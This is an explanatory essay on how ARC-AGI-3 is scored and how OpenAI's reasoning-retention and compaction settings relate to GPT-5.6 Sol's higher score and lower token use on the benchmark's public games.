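# Context compaction and GPT-5.6's score and efficiency on ARC-AGI-3

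## What does ARC-AGI-3 ask of a model, and how is it scored?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built to test how efficiently an AI system can learn something unfamiliar. The system gets no instructions. It sees a coloured grid, takes an action, sees how the grid changes, and has to work out from this what the game is and how to win. The foundation counts the system's actions and compares the total with the number people needed the first time they played the same game.

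OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (29 July 2026) reported that, with two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol roughly tripled its score on the public games while producing about a sixth as much output. One of the settings was compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version from which the model continues. To understand why managing old text should matter so much in a puzzle game, we first need to know how the games work and what the score counts.

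### Models, tokens and harnesses

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. OpenAI says its models use about one token for each cell of the grid in these games. The context window is the text available to the model when it produces its next token, and it can hold only a limited number of tokens. A model can use information from fifty moves ago only if that information is in the window in some form.

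Many current models also write private reasoning, hidden from the user, to work through a problem before they answer. This text takes up room in the window like any other text. A developer can keep it there for later turns or discard it.

The harness is the program that sits between the model and the game. It shows the model each new grid, passes the model's action to the game, and controls how much of the history the model sees. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), a controlled study on these same games, adds that a harness can also supply tools, organise planning and set how often it calls the model. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and the harness can make a very large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model than GPT-5.6, scored at best 62.7% in one of the foundation's two harnesses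 and 99.9% in the other. When the benchmark came out in the spring of 2026, the best frontier model had scored 0.5%.

### What the player sees and does

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its April technical report, describes the format in full. Each observation, or frame, is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Nothing moves while the player is thinking, but an action sometimes returns several frames in a row, for example to show an object sliding across the board.

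A model can choose from seven actions and a reset. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the first four actions correspond loosely to up, down, left and right, the fifth is specific to each game (such as rotate, pick up or fire), the sixth clicks on a cell at given coordinates, and the seventh undoes the last move. A game may offer only some of these. The game ls20 uses only the four directions, while ft09 uses only clicks, but the model can click on any of 4,096 cells each turn.

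The prompt for the official runs begins: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest covers only how to reply. The model can see which level it is on, but nobody tells it how ARC Prize will score its play.

The designers also tried to keep ordinary knowledge from helping much. The games contain no letters, digits or familiar pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". They assume only what the foundation calls core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, that one shape can be inside another, and that some objects pursue goals. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two of roughly ten human testers independently finished every level on their first attempt. Some games are much harder than others. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten players of the game r11l finished it, while only two of the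 fourteen who tried bp35 did.

### Why later levels depend on earlier ones

Every game has at least six levels. The 25 public games have between six and ten each, with 183 levels in total. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that random play occasionally completes it. In later levels, the designers wanted the difficulty to come from combining what the player has already learned.

The game ls20 is a good example. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes its levels in the preview version. On level 1, the player learns to move and finds that touching a certain object changes the shape of a key, which must have the right shape before the exit will open. Level 2 adds pellets that refill a limited supply of steps. On level 3, the key has a colour as well as a shape. By the last level, the player can see only part of the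 board. A player who gets there without knowing what the key-changing object does will struggle, because they must work it out with a partial view and a limited number of steps.

The game gives very little help with any of this. Rudakov and his co-authors point out that the only feedback is the completion of a level. But the games are deterministic, and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes every attempt at a level as starting from exactly the same state. A correct observation about how a button works therefore stays correct when the same situation recurs, so it is worth keeping.

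However, not everything learned on one level is worth keeping for the next. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) read the files an agent wrote to follow what it carried between levels. An early version of their agent cleared the first level of the game wa30 using a theory about "pushable boxes", then failed the second level by relying on the same theory. In another game, su15, a later agent had written a simulator for level 5. When it rewrote the program for level 6, it kept five functions, which held the rules of the game, and replaced four, which covered the player's disc, the other pieces, the units that chase it and the winning condition. At each new level, the player has to separate the rules of the game from the facts of one level, which it cannot do if it no longer has the evidence.

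At one token per cell, a frame takes around 4,100 tokens. *Memento 3* (2026) gives human action counts for the public games, which average about 685 per game. If each action returns a single frame, a game of that length produces some 2.8 million tokens of grids, not counting the model's own output. Some of this has to be dropped or shortened, and the harness determines what to drop.

### The score

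ARC Prize calls its measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). For each level, it ranks the people who completed that level on their first try by number of actions and uses the upper median as the human baseline. If four people finished, the baseline is the third-best result. The baseline therefore reflects only people who completed the level, who are a small minority of those who played on the hard late levels of some games.

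Let $h_\ell$ be the human baseline for level $\ell$ and $a_\ell$ the number of actions the AI took. If the AI completes the level, its level score is

$$S_\ell = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^2\right)$$

and if it does not, the level score is zero. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit, and taking ten times as many earns one percent. The foundation squares the ratio because it thought that half credit for double the actions was too generous.

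Squaring the ratio also increases the penalty for forgetting. Suppose the baseline for a level is 40 actions, and a player who would otherwise match it spends 20 more relearning what a control does. The level score drops from 100% to 44%.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. There is also a ceiling, which depends on how far the player got. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the AI completed the first $k$,

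$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right)$$

The final RHAE is the plain mean of $E$ over all the games, as a percentage.

The foundation has published two versions of the cap on level scores. The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of about 1.32, but the text of the same report gives the maximum as 115%. The current rule, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, limits a level score to 1.15, and *Memento 3* also applies the cap after squaring. The two versions give different scores only on levels that the AI finishes with at least 7% fewer actions than the human baseline.

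ARC Prize changed the scoring rules on 14 April 2026, more than three months before OpenAI's post. According to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, the baseline moved from the second-best player to the median player, and the cap rose from 1.0 to 1.15. ARC Prize had found that a single lucky human run could set an unreasonable standard, and that one weak level could drag down the score for an otherwise excellent game. It estimated that the two changes together shifted scores by about half a percentage point.

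### A six-level example

Take a game with six levels. The weights add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21.

| How the AI plays | Game score |
|---|---|
| Clears level 1 only, matching the human baseline | 1/21 = 4.8% |
| Clears levels 1 to 3, matching the baseline | 6/21 = 28.6% |
| Clears levels 1 to 5 in half the human actions | 15/21 = 71.4% |
| Clears all six with twice the human actions | 25% |
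| Clears all six with 1.5 times the human actions | 44.4% |
| Clears all six, matching the baseline | 100% |

In the third row, five level scores of 1.15 would give a weighted average of 82.1%, but the ceiling limits a player who never finishes level 6 to 71.4%. Speed can make up for a weak level only if the player finishes the game. If the player scores 1.15 on each of the first five levels and takes 1.2 times the human actions on the sixth, the average is just above 100%, and the game counts as 100%.

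Level 6 alone carries as much weight as the first three levels together, so most of the credit is for the later levels, where the player needs the most accumulated knowledge. Quite different ways of playing can earn similar scores. A model that plays three levels as well as a person and then gets stuck scores 28.6%, while one that completes all six but takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25%. A higher score can therefore mean that the model cleared more levels or that it cleared the same levels in fewer moves, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

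### The action cut-off

In its official evaluations, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions as the human baseline for a level. On the first level of wa30, where the baseline is 71 actions, the limit is 355. ARC Prize does this to save money, since a full evaluation of a frontier model can cost tens of thousands of dollars. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed at the limit would earn only 1/25 of its credit, or 4%.

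That is right for the level in question, but less clearly right for later levels. A model cut off on level 3 of a six-level game also loses its chance at levels 4, 5 and 6, which carry 15/21 of the weight. It might have played those levels well if it had come to understand the game on its four-hundredth move. How often this happens would have to be measured, but a model that keeps relearning the same thing can lose the rest of the game as well as some efficiency.

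### What does not count

ARC Prize counts resets and every move in a failed attempt as actions, but not reasoning, tool calls or anything else that does not change the state of the game. A model that writes a hundred tokens before each move gets the same score as one that writes a hundred thousand, if their moves are the same. Wu and colleagues point out that this creates an incentive to go back over the record of earlier actions, because every action used to test how something works lowers the score and rereading the record does not.

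ARC Prize chose this measure because it wanted to know how much experience of a game a system needed before it could play. Measures of cost show how much computation the system used. The foundation publishes the cost of a run next to the score, as a separate figure.

OpenAI's result therefore leaves two things to explain, the higher score and the sixfold fall in output tokens. The fall in tokens could not have raised the score by itself, and the higher score did not require fewer tokens. Better access to earlier play might well have produced both, but it could have raised the score only by changing which moves the model chose.

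### Public and semi-private games

The 135 games fall into three sets. Anyone can play and inspect the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 unpublished, semi-private games to score commercial models for its official leaderboard. These are called semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the games to another company's servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other 55 games are fully private and are used for the foundation's prize competition.

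OpenAI ran its comparison on the public set. Percentages from the public and semi-private sets are not interchangeable, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about how the sets compare. The April report called the public games "materially easier" than the private ones. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public set as harder than the semi-private set and expects semi-private scores to be higher.

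ARC Prize never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard, because developers can study those games and tune a system to them. This is a serious problem for measuring how well a model handles novelty, but a smaller one for comparing the same model on the same 25 games under two harnesses, because any familiarity with the games was present in both runs.

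## What exactly did OpenAI report?

Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, who wrote the post for OpenAI, were initially puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.4%. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, and had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

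Sol did not seem bad at games in general. It had played FireRed from images alone and had beaten the card game Slay the Spire while running in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex uses both of the settings that OpenAI later switched on for ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces to see where the two models went wrong. Bigio and Sanders followed that example with Sol's attempts and saw that the model thought for a long time before each action and made little progress.

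ARC Prize had attributed Sol's failures to its reasoning. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, quotes the foundation's view that Sol almost always works out a game's core mechanics but cannot combine what it has learned into a working plan once the chain of inference gets deep. Bigio and Sanders blamed much of the trouble on the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages as the history grew. A model that keeps losing its earlier reasoning would also struggle to combine what it has learned, so the replays fit both explanations. Running the same model in a different harness is a better way to tell which is right.

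### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI rebuilt the harness on its Responses API, the current version of the interface through which developers' programs use its models. With each request, the new harness passes along the identifier of the previous response, and this keeps the model's earlier reasoning in its context. OpenAI also turned on compaction in place of dropping old messages. Sol then played the 25 public games at "max", its highest reasoning effort. (Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it answers.)

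The size limit also changed. ARC Prize's harness cut the history at 175,000 characters, while OpenAI's allowed 175,000 tokens. OpenAI considers the two limits similar because most of the text consists of grids, at one token per cell. The limits are similar for grids, but a token of ordinary English covers about four characters, so the new limit leaves more room for notes and reasoning. This favours the new harness, though probably only slightly.

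The baseline may well come from ARC Prize's evaluation. OpenAI's baseline is 13.3%, and *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives Sol's public score as 13.33%, next to its verified semi-private score of 7.78%. If OpenAI reused that result, ARC Prize ran one half of the comparison and OpenAI ran the other, so the runs could differ in more than the named settings. For example, Bigio and Sanders do not say whether they kept ARC Prize's cut-off on actions.

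### The results

On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output tokens fell to about a sixth. The gain is 25.0 percentage points, or a factor of 2.9, which OpenAI rounds to three. Together, the two changes give

$$\frac{38.3}{13.3}\times 6 \approx 17$$

times as much score per output token. OpenAI gives the sixfold figure only as a round number. If the true value lies between 5.5 and 6.5, the result is somewhere from 16 to 19.

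Most of this ratio comes from the fall in tokens, so it is easy to misread. A model that cleared a few tutorial levels and then stopped could get a high score per token while learning almost nothing about the games. Sol's result is impressive because its score also rose.

Each of the 25 games can add at most four points to the total, so a score of 13.3% equals full marks on 3.3 games, and 38.3% equals full marks on 9.6. The points presumably came from more games than that, many of them unfinished.

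OpenAI shows only one game in detail, cd82, in a sped-up video with the two harnesses side by side. No frontier model on the leaderboard for this game had solved any level beyond the first. With the new harness, Sol solved all six levels. In ARC Prize's human study, eight of the eleven people who tried the game finished it. cd82 could add at most four points to Sol's overall score, so at least 21 of the 25 points gained came from other games. OpenAI gives no individual scores for those games.

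### The human score of 48%

OpenAI also used ARC Prize's logs of human play to estimate that the average human tester scored 48%. By that estimate, Sol's score rose from about 28% of the average tester's to about 80%.

An average human score of around 48% is plausible, even though Alberto wrote that humans "reliably score >90%" and readers may have heard that people can solve every game. The human baseline leaves out the testers who failed a level, and there were many of them. ARC Prize lists 342 human attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) ended with the whole game solved.

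The exact figure depends on whether one averages over attempts or over games. The game lp85 accounts for 54 of the 342 attempts, and most of the others for between 10 and 15, so averaging over attempts gives lp85 far more weight. OpenAI does not say which average it used. The testers also had a time limit, which Sol did not. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them at 30. Some might have solved more levels with more time, so I would treat 48% as a rough guide to how an ordinary person did in that study, not as a limit on what people can do.

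### Comparing 38.3% with other scores

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Sol's 7.8% in the official harness and with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Neither comparison is valid, because both of those scores, unlike the 38.3%, come from the semi-private games.

| Model | Score | Games | Harness | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
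| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | Max |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public | ARC Prize's | Max |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's | Max |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private | ARC Prize's | High |

On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the old harness and 38.3% with the new one, a 2.9-fold increase. OpenAI's post opens with a score of 7.8% and does not mention that it comes from a different set of games, the semi-private ones, so readers could easily mistake the gain for a fivefold improvement. Sol's score with the old harness was already 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones.

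With the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games if the settings had multiplied its score by the same factor as on the public games, or about 33% if they had added the same number of points. Opus 5's 30.2% lies between these estimates, so we can't tell from the public result which model would have scored higher. An official run could have settled this, but ARC Prize's *Results*, with entries up to 20 November 2026, still lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%.

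The comparison with Opus 5 has two further problems. First, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the foundation tested the model only at high effort because it had little time, while OpenAI ran Sol at max. There is no standard correction for this difference. When ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra in its Standard harness, which lets a model keep visible notes but not private reasoning, going from high to max raised the score from 54.8% to 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the provider's own reasoning retention and compaction, the same change lowered the score from 99.9% to 98.6%. Second, OpenAI chose the context settings for its own model, while Opus 5 played in ARC Prize's harness. A fair comparison would use the same games and give each model its own provider's settings.

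### Are the public games easier?

Mixing up the two sets would matter less if they were equally hard, but ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of their difficulty. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (1 June 2026), it attributed Claude Opus 4.8's higher score on the public games (4.9%, against 1.4% on the semi-private ones) to the public set's easier design. It had reversed its position by the time of its *Official Testing Policy*, which dates from after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

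Sol's results fit the earlier account. In ARC Prize's harness, it scored 5.5 points higher on the public games. Under the later policy, a difference of up to 15 points between the sets counts as good agreement, so this gap would not be suspicious, but it runs in the opposite direction from the one predicted in the policy. ARC Prize gives no figures to support its change of view. Results from stronger models may have prompted the change, since those models could have difficulty with different games.

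Public scores may be higher because the public games are easier, but text about those games could also have ended up in a model's training data. Both Opus 4.8 and Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones. I think 38.3% probably overstates what Sol would have scored on the semi-private games in July, though nobody has published the run that would show by how much.

### What OpenAI left out

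The most important omission is a score for each setting on its own. The text and captions of OpenAI's post give results only with both settings off and with both on, and The Decoder describes OpenAI's chart as comparing the same two conditions. Bigio and Sanders first describe the effect of retaining reasoning, saying that Sol thought for less time before each action and played more coherently. They then say that "the next improvement" came from compaction. This suggests that they watched Sol play with retained reasoning alone, but they give no figures for it.

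OpenAI also does not say how many times it ran the games, or how much the score varied between runs. ARC Prize uses a single run for its official scores, and repeating one is expensive. Alberto estimates that Sol's official evaluation at max effort cost close to $20,000.

Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gain. Suppose each game's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a lot on a scale from 0 to 100. If the games varied independently, the average over 25 games would have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the difference between two such averages would have one of about 8.5. A gain of 25 points is nearly three times that. So I am fairly confident that the new harness helped, but much less confident that it raised the score by a factor of 2.9 rather than 2 or 4.

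The token figure is incomplete too, because OpenAI reports only output. The model also processes its history as input on every turn, which can take up to 175,000 tokens for a single move when the history is near the limit. Over several hundred moves, the input can reach tens of millions of tokens. Compaction shortens the history, so it may have reduced the input as well, but OpenAI doesn't report the input count or cost for either run. It also doesn't say whether the sixfold saving accounts for the tokens the model used to produce the compacted histories.

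A sixth of the output tokens should not be read as a sixth of the price, as ARC Prize's later report on GPT-6 Astra shows. At max effort, the Provider Adapter harness cut the cost of the semi-private run from $26,098 to $17,332, or by about a third. Across both sets, on the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer total tokens with the Provider Adapter. These reductions are large but far smaller than sixfold. They do not contradict OpenAI's figures, because Astra is a different model and total tokens include input.

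Finally, OpenAI does not report how often compaction happened. The human average for the public set is 685 actions per game. At about 4,100 tokens per frame, a game of that length would fill a 175,000-token window about sixteen times. A short game might never fill it, in which case any gain would have to come from the retained reasoning or something else. With a count for each game, readers could have checked whether Sol improved most in the games where compaction happened most often.

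## What did the original harness make the model forget?

The original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so from the second move onwards the model had a record of its earlier moves but not of its reasons for them. Later in the game, the harness also discarded the oldest grids and moves.

### One turn of a game

ARC Prize now calls this harness Standard. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, describes it from the code as it stood in September 2026, and OpenAI's account from July agrees on the main points. A turn goes like this:

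1. The harness sends the model the system prompt, the history so far and the newest frame, all as text.
2. The model reasons in private, sometimes at great length.
3. The model writes a visible reply, which has to name an action and can also contain notes.
4. The harness plays the action, adds the reply to the history and discards the reasoning.
5. If the history has passed 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns.

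According to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the model's reply can be ordinary text that names an action, or a short piece of structured data containing exactly one action. A model that sends only the structured data leaves no record of its thinking.

In the game cd82, the third action rotates a container and the fifth dips it in paint. The model might press the third action to test whether the container's direction affects where the paint goes, and reply only "ACTION3". On the next turn, it can compare the two grids and see that the container has rotated, but it can't see what it was trying to find out. It may return to the same question or start on a different one. About forty turns later, the two grids are gone too, and the surest way to find out what the third action does is to press it again, which counts against the score.

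### Why notes were only a partial substitute

The model could have kept its question by writing it in its reply. The system prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* ends with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." By September, ARC Prize's wording was more explicit: "Include any context you want to carry forward in your reply". It is unclear which wording Sol received. Neither sentence states that the model's private reasoning will disappear, or that old replies will eventually disappear too.

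OpenAI trains its models in conversations that keep the models' earlier reasoning, so Sol probably had little practice copying its conclusions into its replies. The notes OpenAI found in Sol's runs were brief.

The harness also drops the model's notes along with the turns that contain them. To keep a fact for a whole game, the model has to copy it repeatedly, each time into a new reply before the harness drops the old one. It also has to recognise that the fact is important, often before anything in the game shows that it is.

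Lencevicius tested how well this works with GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. In short artificial episodes, the model saw a fact early on and needed it later to choose among ten options, after the harness had dropped the turn containing it. Without an invitation to take notes, the model chose correctly in 7.5% of 200 episodes, about the rate expected from guessing. With the September sentence in its prompt, it chose correctly in 28.5%.

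The notes held the needed fact in only 21.5% of the episodes, and the model used it in every one of them. Guessing in the remaining episodes would add roughly eight points, which accounts for the rest of the score. So the model failed because it hadn't written the fact down or hadn't kept copying it.

A stronger model can take much better notes. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra kept precise notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans, in its own shorthand. For example, at frame 708 of the game wa30, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record its position, that it was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. Even so, Astra did far worse with notes alone than in the harness that kept its reasoning.

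Astra's scores at low effort may be further evidence that discarding the reasoning lowers scores. In the Standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none". In the Provider Adapter harness, low effort scored slightly higher than "none" (98.0% against 96.7%), as one would expect. A plausible explanation for the reversal in the Standard harness is that a model with its private reasoning switched off thinks in its visible reply, which that harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain the reversal, and it could have other causes.

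### How far back the model could see

If the harness writes each of a frame's 4,096 cells as a single character and starts a new line for each of the 64 rows, a frame takes about 4,160 characters, and 175,000 characters hold

$$\frac{175{,}000}{4{,}160} \approx 42$$

frames. That is close to the most the model could ever see. A separator between cells would halve the number. OpenAI's remark that 175,000 characters and 175,000 tokens come to much the same thing, at one token per cell, suggests that the harness used few separators, if any.

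Animations can shorten the view much more. *VISTA* (Han, Hu et al., 2026) reports that the official harness keeps up to seven frames for a single action.

| What each turn adds to the history | Characters per turn | Turns in view |
|---|---|---|
| One frame and no notes | 4,160 | 42 |
| One frame and a note of 1,000 characters | 5,160 | 33 |
| One frame with a separator after every cell | 8,192 | 21 |
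| Seven frames and no notes | 29,120 | 6 |

Most games probably fell between the extremes, since only some moves set off an animation. The second row also shows that the more notes the model writes, the sooner it loses the grids.

According to Han and colleagues, the human baselines for the public games range from 171 actions for cd82 to 1,843 for wa30. The average over all 183 levels is about 94 actions. With only 42 turns visible, a model playing an average level at human speed would therefore lose the start of the level before it was halfway through. In its official run on the public games, Sol took 10,619 actions, or about 425 per game, so by the end of a typical game at most the last tenth was still visible.

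Even efficient play would not have kept the whole game in the model's view. Han and colleagues built a harness in which Claude Opus 5 finished all 25 games, and its shortest winning runs still took 75 actions. Weaker play makes the problem worse because the runs are longer. Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash five times in a close copy of the Standard harness, on four of the public games. The runs lasted between 214 and 365 actions, at least five times as many as the model could see, and none finished a game.

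The harness also drops messages in an unfortunate order, starting with those from the tutorial level, on which the later levels build.

The model can recover some of what it loses. In another version of Lencevicius's test, GPT-6 Luna could look the fact up again, which it did, and it chose correctly in all 200 episodes. In ARC-AGI-3, the model can similarly press a button again to see what it does, but each repeat lowers the score. Other evidence is harder to recover, such as the position that completed level 1, which may be the best clue to the game's aim.

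Old grids can be useful even within a level. Han and colleagues' harness stores every frame and lets the model retrieve any of them. In one game, after the board reset, the model retrieved four frames from the preceding 22 turns to reconstruct the map. In the original harness, a run of long animations would have pushed most of those turns out of view.

### What failure looked like

On 1 May 2026, almost three months before OpenAI's post, ARC Prize published its replay analysis of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, coding agents compared the models' reasoning with it, and a person then checked the findings. Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18% on the semi-private games, even lower than GPT-5.5.

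In the most common failure, the model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that the third action rotated the container, and by its sixth that the fifth action dipped the container in paint. It never combined these findings to work out that the task was to turn the container the right way and dip it to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner, and it scored zero.

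Discarded reasoning could explain how this began. Whatever Opus concluded at step 4 was gone by step 5 unless it had written it down, so it may never have seen its conclusions from steps 4 and 6 together. Dropped messages can't explain it, because both steps were recent enough for the model to see. A better player could still have worked out the connection from the two grids. Sol later solved all six levels of this game with OpenAI's settings, which is consistent with the harness having caused the problem, although Sol is a much stronger model than Opus 4.7.

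GPT-5.5's play looks more like forgetting. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it correctly described the mirror effect but then kept reinterpreting the game as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize called this a failure to compress, meaning that the model never condensed its observations into a single theory. A model that can't see its previous interpretation and has to form a new one on every move would plausibly drift like this.

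GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize had it play again in a mode designed to elicit fuller descriptions of its thinking. If those descriptions were part of the visible reply, the harness would have kept them, and GPT-5.5 would have forgotten less in the games ARC Prize studied than in the ones it scored.

Opus 4.7 also struggled in ar25. It understood the mirrored movement by step 4 and cleared the first level. On level 2, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror line could move, but then started imagining rules about punching holes. By step 227 the harness had long since dropped the first level from the context, and it dropped the reasoning behind the new discovery one move later. Both losses could have contributed to the mistake.

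Forgetting is a poor explanation for Opus's failure in ka59. Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported the active character. The belief was wrong, but the level could be finished despite it. On level 2, which required the player to match shapes and push things, Opus turned the belief into a rule about clicking on each target and never recovered. It still held its theory, presumably because the theory was in its notes or because it drew the same conclusion again from the same grids. A better memory might have helped it notice the contradictions sooner, but it might also have made the theory harder to give up.

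The same goes for mistaking a game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 took ls20, which is about matching a key to an exit, for the arcade game Breakout. A model can make that mistake on its first look at the board, before it has anything to forget. Forgetting might explain why GPT-5.5 didn't drop the idea after testing it, since the harness would have discarded the reasoning in which it rejected Breakout along with the rest.

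### How retained reasoning works

When OpenAI's new harness sends the previous response ID with the next frame, OpenAI's servers put the stored reasoning back into the model's context. The harness never receives the reasoning. A developer who doesn't want OpenAI to store the conversation can instead save the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back with each request.

A separate setting determines how much of this reasoning the model can use. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-5.6 uses all the available reasoning from earlier turns by default, while earlier models use only the reasoning from the current turn. The default made no difference in the original harness, which sent Sol only the visible text of its earlier replies and none of its reasoning.

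For earlier models, whether old reasoning is kept depends on what counts as a turn. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, tells developers to return all the reasoning since the user's last message when the model makes several function calls in a row (structured requests for a program to do something, such as make a move). A single turn can last for many moves if the model makes them through function calls, but if the harness presents every frame as a new message from the user, each move starts a new turn and the old reasoning is dropped. So with GPT-5.5, passing the previous response ID might not have been enough to keep the reasoning from earlier moves.

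Keeping more reasoning in the context does not always help. *Think or Remember* (Wisznia, Groba Alonso et al., 2026) compared agents that kept their earlier reasoning with agents that lost it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles, losing the reasoning cut the share of correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points across four models. But on ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, one small model, gpt-oss-20b, solved 20 of 88 tasks without its earlier reasoning and only 3 with it. In some of the paper's examples, agents repeated old reasoning and actions when they could see them. A player might likewise do better without reasoning like Opus's theory of ka59.

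Retained reasoning also takes up room. According to OpenAI's guide, a single response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. If Sol used 5,000 per move, a window of 175,000 tokens would hold the frames and reasoning of about 19 moves, less than half as many as with frames alone. Keeping the reasoning while still dropping the oldest messages would have made the model lose its early observations even sooner, so OpenAI used compaction to deal with a full window instead.

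## How does compaction work?

The original harness deleted its oldest text. With compaction, the model condenses that text first, so some information from the early turns can stay in the context until the end of the game.

### What the server does

A developer turns compaction on by adding a threshold, measured in tokens, to each request. OpenAI describes the rest in its guide for developers:

1. OpenAI's server assembles the text the model will see, including the earlier history and the newest input, and counts its tokens.
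2. If the count crosses the threshold, the server runs a compaction pass, in which the model condenses the history.
3. The server puts the result into its response as an encrypted compaction item.
4. It prunes old text from the context.
5. The model goes on with its response, working from what remains.

The harness needs very little code for this. In simplified form, its loop looks like this:

```
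previous = none
frame = first frame of the game

while the game is unfinished:
    response = ask_model(new_input = frame,
                         previous_response = previous,
                         compaction_threshold = 175000)
    previous = response.id
    frame = play(response.action)
```

On the server, each request then goes roughly as follows:

```
context = history(previous_response) + new_input
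if tokens(context) > compaction_threshold:
    item = compaction_pass(context)
    context = item + any text the server keeps
continue the response from context
```

The harness never determines what compaction keeps. A developer who prefers to store the history themselves can send the compaction item back with each request and delete everything before it.

The context can briefly exceed the threshold. Fetch Rewards' *Experiment Report* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 by a company building an AI shopping assistant. The threshold was 200,000 tokens, but the context reached 235,203 before one compaction because each request added tens of thousands of tokens at once. Adding a game frame of about 4,100 tokens would exceed the threshold by much less.

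### Three ways to start a compaction

Developers can let the server decide when to compact, as above, or choose the time themselves. To choose it themselves, they can either add a trigger to the end of an ordinary request or send the whole history to a separate address, the compact endpoint, which returns a shorter version.

| Method | Who chooses the moment | What the server returns | What else it carries over |
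|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The server, at the threshold | A compaction item, inside the normal response | Tools the developer added mid-conversation, and the latest changes to reasoning effort and output format |
| Explicit trigger | The developer | A compaction item | None of these; the developer has to supply them again |
| Compact endpoint | The developer | A complete new context containing a compaction item | Some of the earlier messages, but not the added tools or changed settings |

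The compact endpoint accepts a history only if it still fits in the model's context window, so a developer has to call it before the window overflows. OpenAI's *Compaction*, an earlier version of the guide, covers the automatic mode and the endpoint but doesn't describe an explicit trigger. OpenAI probably used the automatic mode for ARC-AGI-3, since it described compaction as a setting it switched on.

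According to OpenAI's *Compact conversation*, the reference page for the endpoint, the new context consists of all the user's messages followed by a single compaction item. If a game harness sends every frame as a user message, the endpoint would keep them all and condense only the model's reasoning and replies, which would save little room. If the frames arrive as function call results, compaction can replace them. OpenAI hasn't published which arrangement its harness used, or whether the automatic mode also keeps user messages.

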